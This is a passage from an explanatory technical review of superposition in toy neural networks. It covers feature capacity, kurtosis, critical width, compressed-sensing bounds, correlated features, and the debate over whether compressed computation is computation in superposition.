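To find out when returns diminish, one needs to know how the loss depends on capacity. Scherlis and colleagues calculated this for a model with a quadratic nonlinearity, which must compute a weighted sum of squares:

y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

The network has m neurons, fewer than the number of features. Each neuron squares a linear combination of the inputs, and the output is the sum of these squares plus a bias:

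y′ = Σ_k (Σ_i W_ki x_i)² + b

The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Scherlis and colleagues call v_i the importance of feature i, but it is a coefficient in the target, not a weight on the error. Dropping a feature with twice the coefficient adds four times as much to the loss.

The result depends on the kurtosis κ, the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x². It is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. A normal distribution has κ = 3. With the best bias, the expected loss is

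L = (κ − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

The first sum is the error in the coefficients of the squares x_i². The second comes from products x_i x_j, which are absent from the target but appear in the output when directions overlap. Higher kurtosis gives more weight to the first sum, so the model can lower the loss by improving the coefficients, even if this makes the directions overlap more.

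By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature i with all other features add up to |w_i|⁴(1/C_i − 1). The loss therefore splits into a separate term for each feature, which depends only on its length and its capacity. Choosing the best length leaves

L_i = 2(κ − 1)v_i² (1 − C_i) / (2 + (κ − 3)C_i)

The loss falls from (κ − 1)v_i² for a dropped feature to 0 for one with its own dimension. At κ = 3, the denominator of the loss is constant, so the loss falls linearly as capacity increases. Above 3, it falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so returns diminish. Below 3, it falls faster and faster, so returns increase, no features share a dimension, and the m features with the largest coefficients get one each.

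For κ above 3, setting the marginal returns of the shared features equal gives

C_i = ((κ − 1)/(κ − 3)) · v_i/λ − 2/(κ − 3), clipped to the range from 0 to 1

The number λ is the same for all features and is set so that the capacities add up to m. It is related to the common marginal return by μ = 2λ². A feature gets a dedicated dimension if v_i is at least λ, and the model drops it if v_i is at most 2λ/(κ − 1). Features between these two thresholds share dimensions, so the largest coefficient among them can be up to (κ − 1)/2 times the smallest. This ratio is 1 at κ = 3 and grows as the features become sparser.

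If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly over a range that is symmetric about zero, then κ = 9/(5p), and the threshold κ = 3 corresponds to p = 0.6. If the active values are instead +1 or −1 with equal chance, κ = 1/p and the threshold is p = 1/3. If they follow a normal distribution, κ = 3/p, so any sparsity puts κ above the threshold. A feature can also exceed the threshold when its values are almost never exactly zero. For example, a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, has κ = 6.

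The threshold of 3 applies to this loss when the features are independent and centred on zero. Shi and colleagues caution against applying it to other models without checking those conditions. The budget rule is more general because it does not depend on this loss or this definition of capacity.

### An example with four features

Suppose that four features have coefficients 4, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.2 and that the layer has two dimensions. The capacities below are computed from the formula:

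| κ | p (evenly spread values) | v = 4 | v = 1.1 | v = 0.9 | v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Above 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

At κ = 9, λ is 1.6. The first feature's coefficient is above that, so the feature gets its own dimension. The cutoff for dropping a feature is 2 × 1.6/8 = 0.4, so the model drops the last feature. The middle two share the remaining dimension, and the one with the larger coefficient gets slightly more of it.

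The weights that achieve this are simple enough to write out. One choice is w_1 = (2, 0), w_2 = (0, 0.97), w_3 = (0, 0.82) and w_4 = (0, 0). Apart from the bias, the output is then

4x_1² + 0.93x_2² + 0.67x_3² + 1.58x_2x_3

The first coefficient is exact, the next two are somewhat too small, and the last term should not be there. The expected loss is about 3.5. It would be 6.8 if the second feature took the whole second dimension and the third feature were dropped. At κ = 2, however, dropping the third feature gives the lower loss, 0.85, compared with about 1.35 for dividing the second dimension 0.58 to 0.42 between the two features.

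In this example, the second feature keeps its own dimension until κ reaches about 3.44, or p = 0.52. Sharing starts there rather than at exactly κ = 3 because the coefficients 1.1 and 0.9 differ. The fourth feature gets some capacity only when κ exceeds 19, or p falls below about 0.095. The first feature never has to share, because even as κ grows without limit, λ approaches only 2.2, well below 4.

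### How the two toy models compare

Scherlis and colleagues also drew phase diagrams for their model, with six features in three dimensions. They varied the coefficient of one feature and set the other five to 1. The formula gives the boundaries for that feature:

| κ | Model drops it if its coefficient is below | It has its own dimension if its coefficient is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 1.82 |
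| 45 | 0.07 | 2.34 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.5 |

At low kurtosis, the feature jumps from being dropped to getting a full dimension as its coefficient passes 1. Above κ = 3, there is a region where the feature shares dimensions with others, and its capacity rises continuously from 0 to 1 across that region. Diagrams from trained networks matched the calculated one well. The general shape also stayed the same when Scherlis and colleagues replaced the squares in both the target and the network with ReLUs or with GeLUs, which are similar to ReLUs but smoother.

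They then trained Elhage and colleagues' model with the same three nonlinearities. Both models show the same broad pattern. A feature that matters much less than the rest gets no dimension, one that matters much more usually gets its own, and features of intermediate importance share dimensions if they are sparse enough.

The models differ in how features share dimensions. In Elhage and colleagues' model, the capacity stays close to 1/2 over much of the diagram, which suggests that features share dimensions in antipodal pairs. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, but this did not happen with six features in five dimensions.

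The earlier calculation with pairs suggests why. Six features fill three dimensions as three pairs, so one feature can have its own dimension only if the other five fit into two. If features can share only in pairs, two dimensions hold four features, and the fifth must be dropped. When one feature is V times as important as each of the others, keeping it in a pair is better than dropping a feature if p is below 1/(V + 1), which is about 0.01 for V = 100. With five dimensions, only one pair is needed, and two of the less important features can form it, so the most important feature can have its own dimension without any feature being dropped.

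### Small blocks and large blocks

The reason for the plateau at 1/2 lies in the perpendicular groups into which features divide when their capacities add up to m. Scherlis and colleagues call these groups blocks. Within a block, each feature's capacity is proportional to its squared length, and the capacities add up to the number of dimensions that the block occupies. This creates a trade-off:

- A single large block can divide its capacity in any proportions, but these then determine the lengths of all its directions, apart from an overall scale.
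- Several small blocks can each have their own scale, but the capacities within each block must add up to a whole number.

Without a bias, Elhage and colleagues' model correctly reads a feature that is active alone only if the feature's direction has length 1. The two features in a pair therefore need roughly equal lengths, which gives each a capacity of about 1/2. Importance affects whether a feature joins a pair much more than it affects how the pair divides its dimension. The ReLU also favours opposite directions, because it removes negative interference.

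Neither reason applies to the quadratic model. Its loss contains the squares of the inner products, so negative overlap increases the loss as much as positive overlap does. At its optimum, the squared length of every shared feature is λ times its capacity, with the same λ for all of them, as a single block requires. Smaller blocks would have no benefit, and unequal coefficients rarely give capacities that add up to whole numbers in smaller groups. All the shared features therefore end up in one block, while each feature with a dedicated dimension forms its own block.

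The way features are arranged affects how many of them each neuron mixes. Consider four equally important features in a plane. They can form two antipodal pairs along perpendicular axes, or they can point at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Each feature has a capacity of 1/2 in both cases. With two pairs, neurons placed along the axes respond to only two features each. In the other arrangement, at least one neuron responds to three or more features, whichever perpendicular axes are chosen. Scherlis and colleagues therefore suggest that an architecture favouring small blocks could make neurons easier to interpret without removing superposition.

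A feature can have its own dimension without having a monosemantic neuron. The loss determines which features get their own dimension, but it does not depend on whether that dimension lines up with a neuron, because rotating the hidden space leaves the quadratic model's output unchanged, as it does in the basic toy model. In the four-feature example at κ = 9, the first neuron responds only to the most important feature, but after a 45-degree rotation both neurons respond to three features.

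A ReLU on the hidden layer can make features line up with individual neurons, as happened when Elhage and colleagues added one to their model. They used ten features and five neurons, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 models and kept the best. As features became rarer, the neurons changed from monosemantic to polysemantic, and some models contained both kinds. In a related model that computed absolute values, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic.

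## What happens as a network gets more dimensions?

Sparsity and importance determine how a layer divides a fixed number of dimensions, m, among its features. Superposition also depends on m itself. In the toy model, it can increase at first as m grows, even though a wider layer has more room. The model starts to represent features that a narrower model drops, and the number of represented features per dimension rises. This ratio falls only once the model represents every feature.

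### From partial to full representation

Guo and colleagues trained the basic toy model, with its ReLU readout, on 10,000 equally important features. Each feature was active with probability 0.005, so an input had E = 50 active features on average. Active values were drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. Every model started with a random vector of length 1 for each feature, so any feature missing at the end had been lost in training.

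At small widths, the trained vectors fell into two groups, one with lengths of order 1 and the other with lengths close to 0. Within each group, the lengths were nearly equal. The model did not represent the features in the second group, even though nothing in the data distinguished them from the others. At larger widths, the second group was smaller. Above a critical width, m*, it was empty and all 10,000 vectors had nearly the same length. With these settings, the models with 350 or more dimensions represented every feature. Changing the random seed or training for longer made almost no difference.

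The fraction of features represented reaches 1 without a jump, so the transition is continuous. In the two-feature phase diagrams, though, the weights jumped from one arrangement to another. Each feature in the large model is still either represented or not, but with thousands of features the fraction can grow smoothly.

At every width m, the number of represented features, r, was greater than m, so all of these models used superposition. The compression r/m peaked near the critical width. Before the peak, r grew faster than m, so a wider layer can be more compressed than a narrower one trained on the same data. Once all n features are represented, the compression is n/m, which falls as m increases, from about 29 at m = 350 to 10 at m = 1,000 and 2 at m = 5,000.

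### Where the critical width comes from

Guo and colleagues explain the transition with an approximation that treats the represented features as interchangeable. Suppose that r features have vectors of the same length s and the same bias b, while the other n − r vectors are zero. The loss per feature is then

L = (r/n) L_rep + ((n − r)/n) L_drop

With the best bias, L_drop is the feature's variance, (4/3)p − p², or about 0.0066 here. It does not depend on the width. (The trained models usually output 0 for dropped features instead of their average, but this adds only p² to the loss.)

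The loss of a represented feature depends on interference. Before the ReLU, its reading is

s²x_i + s²η_i + b

The term η_i, which Guo and colleagues call crosstalk noise, is the sum of the contributions from all the other active features. Each contribution is the feature's value times the cosine of the angle between its vector and w_i. Dozens of active features make many small contributions of both signs, so the approximation treats η_i as normally distributed with mean 0. Its variance is the number of active represented features, times the average squared active value (here 4/3), times the average squared cosine.

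The Welch bound limits how small that last factor can be. For r unit vectors in m dimensions, the matrix of cosines has eigenvalues that add up to r, and at most m of them are nonzero. Their squares therefore add up to at least r²/m. This sum of squares equals the sum of all squared cosines, including the r ones between each vector and itself. Subtracting those and dividing by the r(r − 1) remaining entries gives

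average squared cosine ≥ (r − m) / (m(r − 1))

The approximation assumes that training reaches this minimum, which it did in a variant that forced all vectors to have equal length but left their directions free. When r is much larger than m, the minimum is close to 1/m, the value that random directions give. With all 10,000 features represented, the standard deviation of the noise is about 0.43 at m = 350 and 0.24 at m = 1,000, compared with an average value of 1 for an active feature.

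It remains to choose s and b to minimise L_rep, and then r to minimise the total. If many features are active but far fewer than m, and m is far smaller than r, the result is roughly

L_rep ≈ 2σ²E²r ln(n/E) / (n²m)

where σ² is the variance of the active values, here 1/3. L_rep grows with r because each additional feature interferes with all the others. The total loss from represented features therefore grows as r², while the saving from dropping fewer features grows only as r. For these active values, the two balance at r = mn / (E ln(n/E)). This reaches n, its upper limit, at the critical width

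m* ≈ E ln(n/E)

For E = 50 and n = 10,000, the formula gives a critical width of 265 dimensions, below the 350 at which the trained models were known to represent every feature. At half the critical width, about 132 dimensions, representing every feature would give the same loss as dropping them all. Representing only some features gives a lower loss than either, because each feature left out reduces interference among the rest.

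The formula predicts how the critical width scales better than it predicts the constant. When Guo and colleagues varied E and divided the width by E ln(n/E), the transitions lined up. But the constant depends on how much the active values vary, and the formula predicts a larger critical width for more variable values, whereas the trained models had a smaller one. Solving the approximation numerically, without the simplifying limits, gives the right trend. The formula also predicts that r/m is constant below m*, which would require ln(n/E) to be far larger than any experiment could make it.

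### The loss on each side of the transition

Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features. It is about (4/3)E/n, which is proportional to the number of active features and hardly depends on the width. Well above m*, where the model represents everything, the loss is about

L ≈ 2σ²E² ln(n/E) / (nm)

Doubling the width then halves the loss, a pattern that also appears in language models. Doubling E from 50 to 100 multiplies the loss by about 3.5, slightly less than the factor of 4 that a purely quadratic law would give, because the logarithm shrinks.

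The trained models followed both trends, though their loss above the transition was slightly lower than predicted. Training made large positive noise values rarer than they would be in a normal distribution. This reduces the loss because most input features are inactive, and with a negative bias, only large positive noise makes their ReLU outputs nonzero.

These formulas also give a rough estimate of how accurately the model recovers the features it represents. At m* the loss is half the variance of the features, which corresponds to an R² of about 1/2. Reaching 0.9 would take about five times the critical width, or roughly 1,300 dimensions, where the compression is about 7.5. The features counted at the peak in r/m therefore have substantial vectors, but many would fail a strict test of recovery. If superposition is defined to require accurate recovery, the most compressed layer is not necessarily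 the one at the transition.

### Unequal frequencies

The features so far were all equally rare. Guo and colleagues studied models with power-law frequencies, where the frequency of the i-th feature was proportional to i^(−a) and the average number of active features stayed fixed. Increasing a, which makes the frequencies more unequal, raised the critical width but lowered the loss at a given width.

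The critical width rises because the rarest features need more room before they are worth including. The loss falls because frequent features get a larger share of the space, which reduces their interference. They need less protection from noise, and they have shorter vectors and less negative biases than rare features. Even a = 0.2 makes the most frequent of 10,000 features about five times as frequent as the average.

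Features divide clearly into represented and dropped only when a is at most about 1. At a = 2, the lengths varied continuously from one feature to the next, with no boundary between the two groups and therefore no critical width.

### Features per dimension in small models

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* changed the ratio of features to dimensions from the other side. It kept the width at 20 and trained models with 40, 80 or 160 equally important features, three for each setting. It counted a feature as having a dedicated dimension if its score on a measure of feature dimensionality was above 0.9:

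| p | 2 features per dimension | 4 features per dimension | 8 features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 or less | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Highest share that 20 dimensions allow | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Many of the entries exceed the limit in the last row, so they cannot be the shares of features that have their own dimensions. They are too high because the score is |w_i|² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)², whereas the capacity C_i has |w_i|⁴ in the numerator. The two are equal for vectors of length 1, but the score is too high for shorter ones. For example, two features that share one dimension with weights of 0.71 each get a score of 1, although their capacity is 1/2. The paper notes that a dropped feature with a tiny leftover vector can also score 1.

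Every feature scores 1 whenever the rows of W are orthogonal and of unit length, as they can be in the best solutions of the linear model. The table is therefore better read as showing when the models leave the linear arrangement. With two features per dimension, most features had left it by p = 0.7. With four or eight, this happened only around p = 0.4. (According to the table's caption, more features per dimension bring on superposition at lower sparsity, but the numbers show the opposite.) The zeros are easier to interpret. At p = 0.2 or below, no feature had its own dimension at any of these ratios.

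The correction also matters for the diffuse arrangement of 160 features at p = 0.01. Multiplying each score of 0.08 by the average squared length, 1.4, gives a capacity of about 0.11. The capacities then add up to about 18 of the 20 dimensions, compared with 13 for the uncorrected scores. This arrangement looks like a small version of full representation. An average input has 1.6 active features, for which the formula gives a critical width of about 7, well below 20. This is only a loose check because the formula assumes a large number of features are active at once.

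Full representation also depends on the features being equally important. In the same paper, a model with eight dimensions represented only 22 of 32 features at p = 0.05 when each feature was 0.9 times as important as the one before. It dropped the ten least important features, even though the formula would give a critical width of about 5.

### How wide a layer must be to read its features back

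The critical width has the same form as a classical result in compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a mostly zero signal from a small number of measurements. If at most k of n features are active, a suitable W with about k log(n/k) dimensions keeps enough information to recover every such input exactly. The decoder searches among all inputs that would produce the same h and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This search is nonlinear and must be run again for each input.

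The next layer of a network applies fixed weights, so the simplest way it can read feature i is with an inner product v_i · h. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how wide a layer must be for such readings of n features to be within ε of the true values on every input with at most k active features. For a fixed ε and values between −1 and 1, they proved that a width of order k² log n is enough and that a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary.

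The k² arises because interference adds up. In the worst case, all k active features push a reading in the same direction, so each overlap has to be smaller than about ε/k. The overlaps between well-spread directions shrink only as 1/√m, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. For k = 5 and a million features, k ln(n/k) is 61 and k² ln n is 345, ignoring constants.

The lower bound holds even if the reading vectors differ from the feature directions. Two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart can be read perfectly if v_1 is perpendicular to w_2 and v_2 to w_1, so the proof can't use only the overlaps between feature directions. Garg and colleagues use the matrix of all products v_i · w_j. Its rank is at most m, its diagonal entries must be close to 1 and its other entries must be small. A theorem of Noga Alon shows that such a matrix needs a high rank. If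 m is too small, every large enough set of features contains a pair with |v_i · w_j| above ε/k. A counting argument from graph theory then shows that some single feature has 2k such products. At least k of them have the same sign, and an input that activates the corresponding k features makes the reading wrong by more than ε.

Adding a bias and a ReLU does not remove the k² either. ReLU(v_i · h + b_i) is positive exactly when v_i · h is above −b_i, so if the ReLU's output shows whether the feature is active, the linear reading already did. The k² limits how many features can be active at once, but for a fixed k, the number of stored features can still grow exponentially with the width.

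Garg and colleagues require success on every combination of active features, whereas training the toy model minimises an average loss. This difference explains why the toy model's critical width grows only as E log(n/E), even though it uses a linear map, a bias and a ReLU. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, analysed both requirements for the toy model's own readout, with on/off features. They asked only whether the right features have positive outputs. For well-spread directions and features that are active independently, the readout succeeds with high probability for up to about m/log n active features. If it must succeed for every combination, the limit is about √m.

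On a typical input, the interference terms have mixed signs and partly cancel, so k terms of size 1/√m add up to about √(k/m). If they all had the same sign, they would add up to k/√m. The width m therefore has to grow in proportion to k to keep typical interference small, and in proportion to k² to keep it small in the worst case.

One of Ivanitskiy and colleagues' examples has 50 unit vectors in 25 dimensions, with an overlap of exactly 1/7 or −1/7 between every pair. If three features are active, the readout is at most 3/7 for an inactive feature and at least 5/7 for an active one, so a threshold between those values always works. With four active features, both readouts can be 4/7, so a threshold is no longer guaranteed to work. Even so, all the active features can be correctly identified with the same vectors on a particular input that has six of them.

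Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives a bound with explicit constants for a purely linear readout. Suppose that the directions are random, there is no other noise and some k features are active. All n readings are then within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

For 50 active features out of 10,000, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the guarantee requires about 5,800 dimensions. The toy model's critical width for the same numbers is about 265. Both widths grow roughly in proportion to the number of active features, but the critical width is only the point at which representing every feature gives the lowest average loss. Even at the larger width, the guarantee covers only typical inputs, so a layer can still misread particular combinations of features. Those combinations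 add more to the loss when they occur more often.

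## Do the rules change when features are correlated or must be computed?

The results so far mostly assume that features occur independently and that a layer only has to store them. But features in real data often occur together, and layers also have to compute new features from the ones they receive. Correlation changes which features can share a dimension with little interference, and computing features takes a much wider layer than storing them.

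### Features that occur together or exclude each other

Two equally important features in one dimension are again enough to see the effect. Suppose that each is active with probability p, that active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the model has a ReLU readout but no bias. The expected losses are:

| Arrangement | Independent | Always active together | Never active together |
|---|---|---|---|
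| Drop one, output 0 | p/3 | p/3 | p/3 |
| Antipodal pair | p²/3 | p/3 | 0 |
| Merge them (weights of 0.71 each) | p/3 − p²/4 | p/12 | p/3 |

In the third column, the features switch on and off together, but their values still vary independently. The antipodal pair then loses its whole advantage, because that advantage depended on the two features rarely being active at once. Merging the two features, as in McGrath's solution for common features, gives a quarter of the loss of dropping one. If the features are never active together, the antipodal pair makes no errors, no matter how common they are.

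Each feature has a capacity of 1/2 in both the antipodal and the merged arrangement, so capacity alone doesn't determine the loss when features are correlated. The loss also depends on whether the overlap is positive or negative and on which features occur together.

Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on both kinds of data. Their correlated features switched on and off together, as in the table, and their anticorrelated features came in sets of which at most one could be active. The models placed correlated features at right angles if there was room. With less room, the models placed these features side by side, so the interference between them was positive. With too little room even for that, the models merged them into their principal component, which keeps the sum of the two features and discards the difference. Anticorrelated features tended to overlap, preferably in opposite directions.

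In one experiment, a model had to represent six features, grouped in three correlated pairs, in only two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, the model arranged them in a hexagon with the two members of each pair next to each other. As the features became less sparse, the members of each pair gradually merged, until the solution was the same as principal component analysis. Superposition therefore works best for sparse features and merging for correlated ones, and the model mixes the two when features are both sparse and correlated.

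With three dimensions and two correlated sets of three features, the models often arranged the features as an octahedron, whose six corners lie at opposite ends of three perpendicular axes. The two features on each axis came from different sets, so features from the same set were perpendicular and didn't interfere. Similarly, in a larger model with two correlated sets, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, although the model as a whole was in superposition. Someone who studied such a model only on inputs from one set could easily miss the superposition.

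### When overlap helps

In the merged pair, half of each feature's reading comes from its partner, which makes the reading better on average. With stronger correlations, overlap can remove the error entirely. Suppose that x_1 marks a date in December, x_2 a date in January and x_3 a date in either month, so that x_3 = x_1 + x_2. Two dimensions can hold all three features if their directions have a squared length of 2/3 and these inner products:

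w_1 · w_2 = −1/3 and w_1 · w_3 = w_2 · w_3 = 1/3

The linear reading of the first feature is then

(2/3)x_1 − (1/3)x_2 + (1/3)x_3 = x_1

The other two readings are also exact. Exact recovery here requires neither sparsity nor a ReLU, even though each feature has a capacity of only 2/3. The earlier result that a linear readout gains nothing from overlap assumed uncorrelated features.

Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. If the features' covariance matrix has rank m or less, a linear model with m dimensions can reconstruct every feature exactly. Once each feature's average is subtracted, the interference in the reading of feature i equals (1 − |w_i|²)x_i, which is exactly the missing part of the signal. In real data, the covariance matrix is only approximately low-rank, and some harmful interference remains.

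To test how realistic correlations affect superposition, researchers trained the basic toy model on text from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. The model used "December" to help reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear together. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98 even though no two of their directions were orthogonal.

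Interference from other words can help the model reconstruct a word, but some of it must be suppressed. Given only "Beatles" as input, the model could barely reconstruct it. On real passages, it reached an R² above 0.5 for "Beatles" and for the band members' surnames. Other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading of "Beatles".

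The model's strategy depends partly on how many dimensions it has. Prieto and colleagues also trained models on 12 synthetic features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model reproduced the circle, as a linear model would. With six to ten, it arranged the features in antipodal pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension.

Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours constructive interference. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires directions of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of represented features. For a linear projection onto m dimensions, they add up to only m. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 for the ReLU solution and 200 for the projection. In the text models, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions and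 weaker ones at 800. Adding weight decay at 800 restored the clear clusters.

Overlap therefore adds error when the activity of one feature carries no information about the other, but it can reduce error when the two are correlated. This benefit lasts only while the correlations hold. A model that reconstructs "Beatles" partly from the surrounding words will do badly on unusual passages. Correlations also make features harder to count, because a word can be recoverable from ordinary text without having a strong direction of its own.

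But a regular arrangement doesn't prove that features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities, but the network still laid them out as a map. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network learned latitude and longitude because computing the direction requires them, and these two features account for the layout of 1,000 cities without any superposition.

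### Computing absolute values

To study computation directly, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of every feature:

h = ReLU(W_1x)

y′ = ReLU(W_2h + b)

Active features took values between −1 and 1. Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing |x| exactly requires two neurons per feature, one for each sign. With three features and six neurons, the network learned this solution.

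The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, which was enough neurons to compute 20 features exactly. Feature i had an importance of 0.8^i, so the 21st feature was about 1% as important as the first. As in the storage model with a ReLU on its hidden layer, neurons became polysemantic as features became sparser. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while some of the others became highly polysemantic.

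Many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several others with smaller weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron nearly all come from its main feature, and the weaker ones come from a mixture. Elhage and colleagues noted that many neurons in language models similarly seem to have a clear meaning if one examines only their strongest activations.

Sharing a neuron for computation is harder than sharing a dimension for storage. In storage, an antipodal pair uses the sign of h to distinguish its two features. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative value, so it loses the sign. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and adds the result to both outputs, then when x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0, both outputs receive 1, although the second should be 0. The network makes this error even though only one feature is active.

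Elhage and colleagues found that the trained network reduced the problem by using unequal weights, which they call asymmetric superposition. In their example, the neuron computes

h = ReLU(2x_1 − x_2/2)

and adds h/2 to the first output and 2h to the second. Each feature on its own then gives:

| Active input | h | Added to first output | Added to second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 = 1 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
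| x_2 = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

With equal weights, both errors would be 1. The unequal weights cut the error in the first output to 0.25 but raise the error in the second to 4. Another neuron corrects the larger error. It responds when x_1 is positive, and its strong negative weight on the second output pushes that output to zero or below before the final ReLU.

When both features are active, the correction can also suppress a correct value in the second output. But an output that is too low can be wrong by at most 1, whereas the uncorrected error was 4. This arrangement suits a pair in which the first feature is more important, because that feature's output receives little interference. It explains most of the sharing in the network that Elhage and colleagues examined, but not every weight.

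### How many features can neurons compute?

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing features can require far more width than storing them. One of their tasks is to compute a list of n pairwise ANDs, each of which is 1 if two particular inputs are both 1. The inputs are all 0 or 1, at most two of them are active at once, and both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition. Ignoring constant factors, the required widths are:

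| Task | Width | For n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Store n features | log n | 14 |
| Compute n features, lower bound | √(n log n) | 3,700 |
| Compute n features, known construction | √n log n | 14,000 |
| Compute n features with one neuron each | n | 1,000,000 |

The lower bound comes from counting. The same n ANDs can appear in n! orders, and the network needs different weights for each. Specifying one order takes about n log n bits, or roughly 18 million for a million ANDs. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of m-by-m weight matrices, then m² must grow at least as fast as n log n. The bound still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed share of the test inputs, as long as that share is less than half.

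The construction gives each AND its own random set of neurons. In the simplest case, each of the two relevant inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the set, and each neuron has a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 if both inputs are active and 0 if only one is. The next step averages the set's outputs to get the answer. The sets overlap slightly, which creates small errors that further ReLU steps remove. The full construction is more complicated because some inputs appear in many ANDs. The resources it needs also grow exponentially with the number of inputs that can be active at once.

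Shi and colleagues point out that the lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in the family. A single function can need a much smaller network. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* gives an example of a network that computes the AND of every pair of d inputs. The list of outputs is fixed, so the weights don't have to specify an order. Even with inputs in superposition, the required width grows only as √d, up to logarithmic factors, although there are about d²/2 outputs. But the logarithmic factors can be enormous. In a version with one input per neuron, the bound grows as the eighth power of log d, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

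The lower bound shows that being able to store a set of features in m dimensions does not mean that m neurons can compute them. It does not give a minimum width for any particular trained network. Language models, for example, compute continuous values, have many active features and don't need to be able to perform every possible task.

### The compressed-computation dispute

Mathematical constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) seemed to provide a trained example. Its network had 50 ReLU neurons and had to output x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each of 100 sparse features. A residual connection carried the input x past the neurons, so the neurons apparently had to supply only the 100 ReLU functions.

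The obvious solution uses one neuron for each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature has an expected squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06, and its error seemed similar across all the features. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also describes it as using several polysemantic neurons for each function. The original paper called this "compressed computation" because its authors weren't sure it was the same as computation in superposition.

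Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another source for the advantage. The original network first embedded its 100 features in 1,000 dimensions along fixed random directions. These directions overlap slightly, so reading the features back from the residual connection returns x − Mx instead of x, where M is a matrix of small mixing terms. The neurons therefore had to produce ReLU(x) + Mx. Several experiments suggested that the mixing term was responsible for the low loss:

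- Without M, networks trained on sparse inputs did no better than the obvious solution.
- A network trained with M lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it.
- Larger mixing terms lowered the loss until their typical size reached about 0.03, after which it rose again.
- The neurons mostly used the 50 directions in which M had its largest eigenvalues.

The extra term makes the task easier largely because of a limit on linear readouts, although Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain the trained solution. The network has no ReLU after its output weights, so its output is a linear readout of 50 neurons. Whatever those neurons compute, such a readout can account for at most 50 features' worth of variance in 100 uncorrelated targets. On the task without mixing, therefore, no network of this form can do much better than the obvious solution, and at p = 0.02 the possible improvement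 is less than 1%.

Mixing makes the targets correlated, so some output directions have more variance than others, and the network can ignore the 50 that vary least. For sparse features and a symmetric random M with entries of typical size 0.03, the lower limit on the loss falls from 0.083 to about 0.056, close to what the trained network achieved. The network's advantage can therefore come from correlations among the targets, without computing 100 separate ReLU functions.

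The limit also makes squared error a poor test for neuron sharing in this architecture. A network that shared its neurons among all 100 features could at best match the obvious solution's error, so failing to beat that error doesn't rule out sharing.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With squared error, the network still computed half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Every other exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly. Heimersheim was also an author of the two earlier papers in the dispute.

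A higher exponent on the error favours many moderate errors over a few large ones. Suppose half the outputs are exact and the other half are wrong by 1. The mean squared error is 0.5, the same as if every output were wrong by 0.71. But the mean fourth power of the error is 0.5 in the first case and only 0.25 in the second.

In the network trained with the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. To test whether these sets of neurons identified the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons. The network's largest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested, all with sets of equal size. The obvious solution had a loss about 28 times the trained network's, while a simplified version with the same sets but only three adjustable numbers had a loss 13% higher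 than the trained network's.

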